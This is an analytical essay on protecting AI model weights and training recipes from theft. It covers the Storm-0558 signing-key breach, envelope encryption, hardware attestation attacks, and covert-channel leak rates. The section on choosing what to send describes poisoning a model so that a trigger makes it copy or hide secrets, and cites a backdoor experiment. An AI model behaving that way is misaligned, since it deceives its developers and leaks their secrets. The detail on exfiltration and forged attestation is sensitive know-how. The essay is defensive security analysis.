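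The fullest account of the damage is in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. It considered Storm-0558 to be affiliated with the Chinese government. In May and June 2023 the group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

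With the key and the flaw together, Storm-0558 could have opened essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to reduce the risk of detection. When the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, tried to recreate the intrusion, it managed every step except forging the token, which required the key.

### Why nobody noticed, and why a 2016 key still worked

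The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid extra for a log that recorded access to individual messages and had written its own alert for unusual entries. Its security staff saw something odd on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. The earliest access Microsoft found was on 15 May, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. The forged tokens went unnoticed for at least a month. Few if any of the other victims had bought the same log. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the intruders' first known access there.

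The theft of the key went unnoticed for longer, but nobody knows how much longer. If it happened in 2021, it went undetected for about two years.

By 2023, the key was seven years old. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed the change. Staff replaced consumer signing keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after this process contributed to a large outage in 2021. It also had no automatic alert for the age of active keys. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up its manual replacements, automated them or had such an alert.

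Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, eight days after the State Department's report. The group almost immediately began sending fraudulent emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that it had no other way in. It also kept trying to use the invalidated key. Microsoft no longer signed anything with that key, so every new attempt had to come from the intruders, which helped investigators trace them.

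### The crash dump that Microsoft never found

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails, so engineers can find the fault. A program that signs login tokens needs the signing key in memory, so its crash dump may contain the key.

In September 2023 Microsoft announced that Storm-0558 had probably stolen the key from a crash dump, though the company had no logs of the theft. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021. Software should have removed the key from the dump, but a timing error left it in, and later scans missed it. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging system on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that system.

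Microsoft corrected the account in March 2024, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The timing error affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. Microsoft had earlier called moving the dump standard practice, but now said only that its rules at the time had not prohibited it. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure environment because of operational errors, and that the group had found it in a debugging system through the engineer's account.

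The Cyber Safety Review Board was less confident. It concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had listed 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and was still working through them nine months after the discovery. It knew that the group had broken into its corporate network in 2021, but had no direct evidence connecting that intrusion with the key. It also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. The Board also criticised the delay in correcting the September account. Microsoft had realised soon after publishing the account that it was wrong and told the Board so in November, but corrected it publicly only in March, after repeated questions.

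The crash dump is therefore a good example of a route out of an isolated system, but there is no evidence that this key leaked that way. Microsoft's correction confirms that the route existed, because its rules had allowed staff to move dumps out. The signing environment was not air-gapped, since employees with special accounts and devices could work in it over the network. In an air-gapped facility, somebody would at least have to carry the dump out. But engineers there also have to diagnose crashes, and someone who believes a dump contains no keys may carry it out.

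### A few bytes against a few gigabytes

The next table gives the sizes of the secrets and of some of the data involved, and how long each would take to leak at the two rates used earlier. Three of the sizes depend on assumptions: a customer with 10,000 tokens, a signing key of 2,048 bits (a common length), and an average email of 75 kilobytes.

| Secret or data | Size | At 1 bit per second | At 5 kilobits per second |
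|---|---|---|---|
| One SecurID seed | 16 bytes | about 2 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
| Seeds for a customer with 10,000 tokens | 160 kilobytes | about 15 days | about 4 minutes |
| Seeds for 40 million tokens | 640 megabytes | about 162 years | about 12 days |
| Microsoft signing key | 256 bytes | about 34 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 60,000 State Department emails | 4.5 gigabytes | about 1,100 years | about 83 days |

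RSA's complete collection of seeds was too large to send through a slow channel in any useful time, and the size of the transfer may be part of the reason an employee noticed it. But a thief interested in one defence contractor would need only that company's seeds, which take up about as much space as a digital photograph.

The emails from the State Department were about 18 million times larger than the signing key, and they came from mail servers that send messages to anyone with a valid token, not from the system that held the key. A limit on how much data could leave the signing system would therefore not have slowed the email theft. The intruders didn't need continued access to that system either, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had broken into it. Similarly, RSA's seed server held none of Lockheed Martin's own data, but seeds from it could help someone log in to Lockheed's network.

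The damage therefore depended on how many systems trusted the secret and how carefully they checked it. According to the Board, Google keeps a database of many of the login credentials it issues. A forged token with a valid signature would fail a check against that database because it would have no entry. Microsoft's mail servers checked only the signature, and for government accounts they accepted signatures made with the wrong key.

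The two breaches may be related. Google's researchers linked at least one entity connected with Storm-0558 to the group behind the RSA theft. If the link is right, some of the same people stole login secrets in both breaches, 12 years apart.

### How far the comparison with encrypted weights goes

A leaked decryption key for model weights would be like the signing key in some ways. Copying it leaves the original in place, so the operator may notice nothing wrong, and the loss occurs elsewhere, where the thief has a copy of the encrypted file. In both cases, forgetting to retire a key is also dangerous, because old backups may still depend on it.

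But seeds and signing keys give access to live systems and do not decrypt anything. Microsoft could end the intrusion by setting its servers to reject one key, and RSA could do the same, more slowly, by mailing out new tokens. Once encrypted model weights are stolen, their owner cannot stop the key from decrypting the stolen copy. Storm-0558 also had access to email only while its key worked, so it had to keep downloading and risk discovery each time. Someone with the encrypted weights and the key gets the whole model at once.

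The State Department's alert has no equivalent for stolen weights either. It worked because every forged token had to pass through a mail server that kept a log, but a thief can decrypt weights on a private computer without leaving a log that the weights' owner can see. The operator's best chance of noticing the theft is earlier, when someone copies the encrypted file or the key.

In one respect, encrypted weights are safer than Exchange Online was. A thief with the decryption key still needs the ciphertext, whereas Storm-0558 could use its stolen key from anywhere as soon as it had it, because Exchange Online was open to the internet.

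RSA's container is the closest match to encrypted weights. If Curry is right, the thieves had half of an encrypted file and came back for a short key, and only the network shutdown stopped them. Such a shutdown might not stop a covert channel. Unlike half of a model's weights, half of the seed file might have been useful, because each seed works by itself.

An AI facility may also hold secrets that are more like Microsoft's signing key than a decryption key is, such as the attestation keys that processors use to prove what they are. A thief with an attestation key could pose as a trusted machine and request the decryption key.

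## Encrypted model weights and the key that opens them

Developers commonly protect a model's weights with envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. To read the weights, a thief needs both the ciphertext, which can run to terabytes, and the 32-byte data key. The thief can take them from different places, months apart.

### How envelope encryption works

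A key management service is a system that stores keys and uses them on request without handing them out. With such a service, a developer can encrypt a 70-gigabyte model and read it again later as follows:

1. A program generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it, which gives about 70 gigabytes of ciphertext.
2. The program sends the data key to the key service. The service encrypts it with the wrapping key and returns the result, the wrapped data key, which is a few dozen bytes long.
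3. The program stores the wrapped data key beside the ciphertext and erases the unencrypted data key.
4. When a machine needs the weights, it sends the wrapped data key to the service. If the machine has permission, the service unwraps the data key and returns it, and the machine decrypts the weights.

If E(k, x) means "x encrypted with key k", the developer ends up storing two things:

ciphertext = E(data key, weights)

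wrapped data key = E(wrapping key, data key)

The wrapping key never has to leave the service, and it is easy to change because the service only has to re-encrypt 32 bytes per model. But one wrapping key often protects many data keys, so a thief who learns it can decrypt every model in the collection, instead of the single model that a data key would decrypt. The thief also needs the wrapped data keys, but whoever copies the ciphertext usually gets those too, because they are stored beside it.

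### From storage to the processor

The weights have to be unencrypted while the model runs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a design in which they are unencrypted only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data even the server's operating system cannot read. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that with a TEE, a cloud company runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it, and the customer controls the data. A developer can therefore rent a server without trusting its owner with the weights.

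The key service must verify that it is dealing with a real TEE. It relies on attestation, in which the hardware provides a signed report of what it is and what software it runs. The signature comes from an attestation key that traces back to the chipmaker. The report contains a fingerprint of the program in the TEE, and changing even one byte of the program changes the fingerprint.

In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the ciphertext is stored in ordinary cloud storage. An untrusted program on the server starts the TEE and copies the ciphertext into it. The program inside the TEE contains no secrets, and anyone may inspect its code. The program creates a new public and private key pair and obtains an attestation report containing the public key. It then sends the report and the wrapped data key to the key service over an encrypted connection. The service checks the signature and the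 fingerprint, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the public key from the report and sends it back. Only the TEE has the matching private key, so only it can recover the data key and decrypt the weights.

This limits what a covert channel can leak, because malicious software outside the TEE can't read the key, even with full administrator rights. To get the key, an attacker has to break the TEE, get malicious code into the program that runs inside it, or trick the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic regard the computers that build the TEE's program as an especially attractive target, since that program must be able to decrypt the weights. They suggest that each party build the program independently and check that the results match.

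The weights then have to reach the AI accelerator, a separate chip that is usually a GPU. Some accelerators have their own TEE and can receive the data key directly. In other systems, the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again with a temporary session key for the transfer, which creates a second ciphertext with a second short key. The paper also describes a simpler arrangement that leaves the link between the two chips unencrypted, but warns that this is not fully secure. Thiergart and colleagues note that even the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a TEE in the main processor.

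A thief can decrypt weights protected by a key service without knowing the key, as long as they have permission to use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over the administrator account of a developer on Amazon's cloud. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key service's policy to grant themselves access, and asks the service to decrypt. The small secret that opens the weights is then the administrator's login, and the wrapping key never leaks.

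A developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, but then has to build it securely. It can also run the service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights effectively requires this for models needing the two highest levels of protection. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest connecting the service only when a machine needs to load the weights, which gives an intruder less time to misuse it.

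### Two thefts, months apart

Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that encrypted weights may sit in storage with weaker security than the TEE, and design the system to assume that an attacker controls that storage. Copies may also exist in backups, at customers' own sites and on drives in transit. The draft SL5 standard requires encrypted physical media for transfers too large for its bandwidth cap.

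This invented example uses the 70-gigabyte model and the slow channel from earlier sections. On 10 January, a contractor copies a backup of the encrypted weights, together with the wrapped data key, from a cloud storage account. The copy takes just over nine minutes at one gigabit per second, and the contractor cannot read any of it.

In April, the developer changes its wrapping key as part of routine maintenance. The key service wraps the data key again under the new wrapping key, but nobody re-encrypts the weights, so the data key stays the same.

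On 10 August, malicious software in the developer's isolated hall finds the data key on a machine that loads the weights without a TEE. It sends the key out nine times to correct errors, at one bit per second, which takes 38 minutes. An ordinary server can decrypt more than a gigabyte per second, so decrypting the contractor's copy with the key takes about a minute.

The theft lasted seven months but needed only about 48 minutes of transmission. The isolated hall leaked 288 bytes, counting all nine copies of the key, and no unencrypted weights ever crossed a network. If the storage company kept its logs for only 90 days, the record of the January download was deleted long before August.

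If the developer had known about the January copy, it could have stopped this theft at any time before 10 August by re-encrypting the weights with a new data key and destroying every copy of the old data key. It would also have had to destroy the old wrapping key, because the contractor had a data key wrapped with it. The stolen backup would then have been permanently unreadable. After 10 August, changing keys can protect only future copies.

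A stolen model can also lose value while the thief waits for a key, because a model that led the field in January may be ordinary by August. But a state that wants a particular dangerous capability may not mind if the model is a little out of date. Copying the ciphertext also takes little enough effort to be worth doing on the chance that a key turns up later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this kind of attack, "harvest now, decrypt later", among the risks of long-term storage.

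The table compares the small secrets in this design, all of which could leak through a slow channel within minutes. A login and an attestation key are useful only to a thief who can also reach the key service.

| Secret | Size | What else the thief needs | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data key | 32 bytes | Ciphertext | One model |
| Wrapping key | 32 bytes | Ciphertext and wrapped data keys | Every model whose data key it wraps |
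| Administrator's login | tens of bytes | Ciphertext and access to the key service | Anything the administrator may authorise |
| Attestation key | 32–48 bytes | Ciphertext, wrapped data key and access to the key service | Any data key that the service releases to that machine |

### When a leaked key opens nothing

A leaked data key is useless to a thief outside as long as no ciphertext ever leaves the facility.

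Few operators can meet that condition for all their models. To meet it, the developer has to train, back up and run the model in the same facility, and destroy failed drives instead of returning them to the manufacturer. This might be practical for a model used only for the developer's own research, but not for one that runs in several commercial data centres or on customers' premises, because each site needs a copy.

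A developer in that position can still use a different data key for each copy. A key that leaks from the isolated hall then decrypts only the copy in the hall, not the contractor's backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly warn against using the same key to protect too many copies of a model. However, somebody has to decrypt and re-encrypt the weights for every new copy, in a place safe enough to handle them unencrypted.

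A thief also doesn't need the key if the developer has forgotten an unencrypted copy from the end of training, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying such copies once the encrypted version is ready. A leaked key remains dangerous as long as any ciphertext it opens still exists. If a key leaks unnoticed this year and the operator sends old encrypted drives to a recycling company next year, the thief can steal the weights then.

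### Forged attestation

The key service releases the data key to any machine whose attestation report passes its checks. In 2025, three teams showed that people with modest equipment could break the security of the hardware that produces those reports.

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, so the board captures only ciphertext. But *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for making attestation withstand physical attacks, traces two of the attacks to a shared weakness. As long as the encryption key stays the same, identical data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues,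 2026), Intel gave up the stronger protection to increase the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* describes how an American team and a Belgian-British team published the first two attacks within days of each other. The American team's attack, WireTap, recovered an attestation key from Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects individual programs. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the setup at about $1,000. The other attack, Battering RAM, could read and change memory protected by SGX, and could falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE that protects whole virtual machines. It used a board that cost less than $50. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

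TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign reports for SGX and for TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines. They also recovered signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest processors.

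In September 2026, a group that included the Battering RAM researchers published a successor, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). It describes a $159 board for DDR5 servers that drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were new. The researchers started their own backdoored virtual machine and got a genuine Intel processor to sign a report that described it as trusted, without extracting an attestation key. They also read a victim's memory in TDX's default mode. A stronger optional mode prevented the memory reads but not the false report.

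| Attack | Products | Memory | Equipment cost | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | DDR4 | about $1,000 | Attestation key stolen |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | under $50 | AMD reports falsified |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel attestation key stolen |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 | Genuine TDX signature on a false report |

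Anyone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report stating that any program is running in a genuine TEE, even when no TEE is involved. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how the TEE.fail team signed a report with nonsensical contents that still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

In the confidential inference design, a thief could put their own public key in such a report and send it to the key service with a stolen wrapped data key. If the service accepted the report, it would return the data key encrypted with the thief's public key, and the thief could decrypt it. The thief would not need a covert channel, and the service's log would show an ordinary request from an approved program.

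Nobody has publicly demonstrated this against an AI developer's key service, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. In the closest demonstration, which used a toolkit for running software inside TDX, Chuang and colleagues passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran an unprotected language-model application that appeared fully protected. The experiment put users' data at risk and did not involve a developer's weights, but a key service that relies on the same evidence could be deceived in the same way.

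### The chipmakers' reply

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks are outside their threat model, the list of attacks they design against. According to the forum post, AMD planned no firmware update. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

Both companies held this position before the attacks. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier documents in which the companies say that their server products do not fully protect against someone with physical access. The position is also reasonable for a well-guarded building, because all four attacks require somebody to open a server and fit a board. *TEE Anchor* notes that this makes machines in tightly guarded data centres harder to attack.

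It fits less well with how people use these products. Customers buy confidential computing largely to protect data from the company that owns the server, and that company's staff can open the case. DDRop requires brief physical access once, and the attacker does everything after that in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get that access. For the most dangerous models, the RAND report calls for TEEs with protection against physical attack, which commercial products do not yet offer.

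Guards also can't protect machines kept elsewhere. A thief can buy a server with the same type of processor, extract its attestation key at home and use that key to send a report to the developer's key service. The service will accept the report if it checks only that the processor is genuine and the program is approved. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend that the service keep a list of individual processors known to be in secure places and reject all others, so that a thief would need the key of a processor on the list.

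An attestation report also does not prove where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attackers who divert a connection, so that the customer checks a legitimate server but encrypts data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

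An air gap makes a leaked attestation key much less useful than a leaked data key, provided the key service is inside the facility and has no outside connection. A thief elsewhere then cannot send the service a forged attestation report, but could still use a data key on any computer that has the ciphertext.

### Attacks that need no visit

The chipmakers' reply does not cover several 2026 attacks that used only software. The attacker needs control of the server's ordinary software, which these TEEs are meant to withstand.

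Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan is the first generation of server processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had designed the derivation so that a break of old firmware would not endanger newer firmware. The processor starts from a root seed, s₂₅₅, and repeatedly applies a one-way function H, which is easy to calculate and infeasible to reverse:

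sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware with security version n gets a key derived from sₙ. Anyone who breaks version 10 can calculate s₉, s₈ and so on, but not s₁₁, so updating the firmware should lock the attacker out. But anyone with the root seed can calculate every value in the chain. Shen and Qin obtained the seed by running their own code on an old firmware version, and could then forge reports for any version, including ones that AMD had not yet released. Nobody can therefore rely on a report that an affected processor's firmware is up to date.

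Two other attacks are not limited to that first generation's seed. *Mior* (2026) shows that malicious software can interfere with how an AMD server sets up its protections, then read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover fragments of data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. In an isolated facility, a method like that could be more useful than a forged report, because if it captured the data key, malicious software outside the TEE would have the key to send through a covert channel. The published summary of *SKYFALL* describes data leaks from protected virtual machines in general, not the theft of a key for model weights.

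### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional account of the near future published in April 2025, describes a theft of encrypted weights. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2, the best model of OpenBrain, an invented American company. The thieves use an insider's login to gain administrator rights on about 25 servers. They use a side channel to extract encryption keys from a virtual machine protected by NVIDIA's confidential computing, then copy the weights during a routine update. Each server sends out about 4 per cent of a three-terabyte file, at just under a gigabyte per second. The thieves have the whole file less than two hours after breaking into the first server, and decrypt the pieces in China with the stolen session keys.

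Some of this now looks more plausible than it did in 2025, since SKYFALL and TEE.fail both recovered data from protected virtual machines, though neither attacked NVIDIA's own chips. But the ciphertext and the keys leave in the same operation, over a data centre's ordinary internet connection rather than a slow channel. At five kilobits per second, the three terabytes would take about 150 years to send. The keys would still get out in a fraction of a second, but they would be of little use. A session key opens only one session's data, so unlike a leaked data key, it would not decrypt an older backup.

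*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the project's supplements, estimates how well AI companies will protect their secrets. It does not treat the theft of an encryption key separately, and mentions NVIDIA's confidential computing only as something that companies probably rely on. It rates a company's protection of its weights by whether the company could stop a given type of attacker from stealing them within two months. For a ten-terabyte model in April 2027, this translates to a transfer rate of five terabytes a month, or about 15 megabits per second. Dean therefore describes restricting fast internet connections out of data centres as the main challenge in reaching the third of five security levels.

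Dean's scale for model weights is sensible if the weights have to leave through the connection. It is of little use to a company whose encrypted backup is already in someone else's hands, because whoever holds the backup needs only the 32-byte key to read the weights. Dean recognises that some valuable secrets are small, and gives algorithmic insights a separate scale based on the loss of a single kilobyte. An encryption key is about a thirtieth of that size, but it does not belong on either scale.

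Dean also reports a poll from an AI security workshop in November 2024, in which 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would probably steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. The question covered theft by any method.

### When the encryption itself weakens

A thief with old ciphertext may not need to steal a key if somebody finds a flaw in the encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that NIST approved to withstand quantum computers.

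The statement is therefore no evidence that anyone can now read encrypted model weights. It does not mention AES, the cipher most likely to protect them, or the methods behind attestation. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027.

Changing ciphers protects only what a company encrypts afterwards, because the company cannot re-encrypt a copy that a thief already has. If someone ever found a weakness in that copy's cipher, the thief could exploit it without any leak from the facility.

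The exchange with the key service creates a similar risk. Each time a machine loads the weights, the data key travels across a network, encrypted with a public key. Someone who recorded that traffic and later broke the public-key method would have the data key, even if AES was still secure. The recording is tiny compared with the weights, and the developer cannot delete it either. To remove this risk, the developer has to keep the exchange off any network that an outsider can record, for example by putting the key service and the machines that use it behind the same air gap.

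## The training recipe: how small it is, what it is worth and how it leaks

An operator can keep a data key behind an air gap for its whole life, because a machine generates the key and nobody has to read it. A training recipe is harder to confine. Researchers work it out, write it down and load it onto the cluster, so copies exist on laptops and in people's memories before training begins. A thief who steals a data key also needs the ciphertext, but a good description of a recipe is enough by itself.

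The RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which came out in July 2026, is about protecting recipes and other algorithmic insights.

### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights into three groups. Some improve a model before or during its main training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model that already exists, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. The rest make a finished model cheaper or better to run. Their definition of insights excludes model weights, raw data, computing hardware and public knowledge.

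Four properties determine how exposed an insight is. A short insight is easier to steal than a long one, because one person can memorise it. An insight that hundreds of engineers need for their work is more exposed than one known only to a small team. The medium matters because a thief needs different methods to steal source code, a slide or an idea in somebody's head. Finally, outsiders can infer some insights from a product's behaviour. Rivals could see that reasoning models worked as soon as companies released them, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

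A thief would also want the insight more if it works on other models and hardware, and if it stays ahead of what everyone else knows for a long time.

The RAND team gives the attention mechanism as its example of an insight that is very valuable and small enough to leak easily. Attention is central to the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Workshop participants said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

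These findings are based largely on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed remotely. They rated how feasible each type of attack was for attackers of different strength, and how well defences would work. The team combined the ratings with published cases and eight interviews to produce a list of 44 attack methods. It took 38 from RAND's 2024 report on model weights and added six specific to insights.

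Most of the 20 experts came from security, and only one was listed as an AI researcher, so the panel was better placed to judge how thieves work than what a recipe is worth. The report doesn't estimate the damage from any particular theft. The appendix it cites for the full scores is about something else, so it is hard to tell how much the experts agreed on each attack.

### From one sentence to 30,000 lines

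Published techniques give a rough idea of how much information a secret one might contain. One of the RAND report's examples is the 2022 "Chinchilla" result, which showed that many developers were training models that were too large on too little text. Its practical advice, to use about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text for each parameter, fits in one sentence.

Another example is direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method for training a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to score answers. The new one needs only a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

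L = −log σ( β × [ log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂) ] )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model assigns to the preferred and rejected answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities it assigned them before this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the setting β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. A competent engineer could implement the method from this paragraph.

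At the other extreme, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention custom training pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines of code. The table gives estimated leak times for insights of different sizes, assuming 50 settings and 30,000 lines of code, with 40 bytes per setting or line.

| Insight | Size | At 1 bit per second | At 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule in one sentence | 100 bytes | 13 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
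| A loss function with its definitions | 300 bytes | 40 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| A table of 50 settings | 2 kilobytes | 4.4 hours | 3 seconds |
| A written recipe of 3,000 words | 20 kilobytes | 44 hours | 32 seconds |
| A pipeline of 30,000 lines of code | 1.2 megabytes | 111 days | 32 minutes |

Even at one bit per second, the rule, the loss function and the settings would leak within hours, and the written recipe would take most of a weekend. Only the code is large enough for a slow channel to be a real obstacle, and compressing it to a quarter of its size would cut the time to 28 days.

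Ordinary speech is faster than the slower of these channels. Reading the 3,000-word recipe aloud at 150 words a minute takes 20 minutes, a rate of about 130 bits per second. By the US Defense Department's 1985 standard, a covert channel that fast counts as high-bandwidth.

### Choosing what to send

The recipe is hard for malicious software inside an isolated cluster to find as well as to send. A data key has a known length and usually sits in a predictable place, but a recipe may be spread over thousands of files, most of them about failed experiments or routine maintenance. At one bit per second, the software cannot send them all for someone outside to sort through. If the channel only carries data outward, nobody outside can send in a question or ask for a different file.

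The attacker has a few ways round this. A training job usually reads its settings from a configuration file, which is short and easy to recognise, so even simple software could find the third item in the table. An insider could tell the attacker in advance which file to take. Malicious software could pick up signals from the hardware instead of reading files, as in the experiment that recovered model architectures from a GPU's radio noise. This would reveal only part of a recipe.

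An AI model could also choose what to leak. One of the six new attacks on RAND's list is to poison a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a date or a phrase, and then copies secrets to a less secure place or hides them in its output. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment as evidence that such triggers are possible. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment didn't involve stealing anything, and a real attack would also need access to the training data. But a model that can read a company's research files can also summarise them, which would reduce thousands of pages to something short enough to send over a slow channel.

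### What a stolen recipe saves

The usual way to put a value on an insight is to ask how much computing it saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. Over that period, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate holds, a developer whose methods are m months out of date needs more computing by a factor of

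2^(m/8)

A developer eight months behind has to spend twice as much as an up-to-date one to get the same result. A developer two years behind has to spend eight times as much, so a model that costs the up-to-date developer $100 million would cost the other $800 million.

That $700 million difference is too high an estimate for one stolen recipe, because it represents everything the field learned in two years, much of it public. The RAND report's examples of valuable insights, including the transformer, Chinchilla and direct preference optimisation, all come from published papers. A thief gains only from what the victim has kept secret and the thief has not already worked out. A secret technique that cut computing needs by a fifth would save $20 million on a $100 million run, and a fifth of the cost of later runs for as long as it stayed useful. The report's figure of hundreds of millions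 of dollars for one insight comes from an invented scenario and is not an estimate.

An average rate of progress also hides differences between techniques. Some save roughly the same proportion at any size, while others help more as models grow. The RAND report credits the transformer with scaling well on parallel hardware, and says that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each input, improve efficiency in some regimes. Suppose that the saving grows with the size of the training run:

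saving factor = (C / C₀)^0.1

C is the computing used and C₀ is the scale at which the technique makes no difference. The exponent is made up for this example. A company training at a million times C₀ would cut its computing needs by a factor of four. A thief with a thousandth of that company's computing would cut its own needs by only a factor of two. The same 20-kilobyte file would therefore be worth less to a small laboratory than to a rival of the victim's size, because the small laboratory spends less on computing and would save a smaller share of it.

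A recipe's value also depends on how long it stays useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A defender can therefore calculate a limit on the channel's rate, as Gligor did for short-lived keys. For a 20-kilobyte recipe that stays valuable for six months, the limit is about 0.01 bits per second. For the one-sentence rule, it is one bit every five and a half hours. A defender could hardly measure a channel that slow, let alone prove that none exists.

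The defender also can't be sure when a recipe has lost its value, because a competitor who discovers the same thing may not announce it.

### What the thief must already have

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is a useful guide to how much hardware a thief would need to use a stolen recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an example of good algorithms making up for limited hardware, since its V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing. DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

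So even a company with excellent methods needed many chips and the staff to use them. The realistic thieves of the most expensive kind of recipe are states and companies that already train large models. They are also the attackers most likely to have the patience and money for a covert channel.

Insights about improving or running an existing model can be cheaper to use. Fine-tuning a published model costs relatively little, and some techniques require only better prompts or software around the model. The RAND report warns that a small team, or even one person, could use such methods to get more out of a model that anyone can download. The insights that cost least to use are therefore often among those that take the least data to send.

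### Know-how that nobody writes down

A written recipe is arguably worth less than it seems. Engineers make many decisions from experience when training a large model, such as when to restart a run that has gone wrong or which warning signs to ignore. A document may list the settings that worked but leave out the many that failed and the reasons one setting depends on another. The RAND workshop treated knowing what doesn't work as part of an insight. A thief who has only the final settings may have to repeat some of the failures to adapt them to different chips or data.

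The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, provides some evidence for this view. Ding copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems while planning a career in China. The Wire China reported testimony from Steve Novak, a defence expert who had read the 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets. He found it very implausible that anyone could use them to replicate all or part of the system. A recruiter in China had earlier passed on one company's worry that Google staff might not adapt well elsewhere because Google relied so heavily on its own internal tools. Investors who turned down a start-up where Ding was chief technology officer wanted a fuller explanation of how its product would work.

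But this evidence is fairly weak. The defence called Novak to argue that the documents were not very valuable. The investors were judging a sales pitch, which could have been bad even if the documents were useful. Prosecutors also offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, so nobody seems to have tried to build anything from them.

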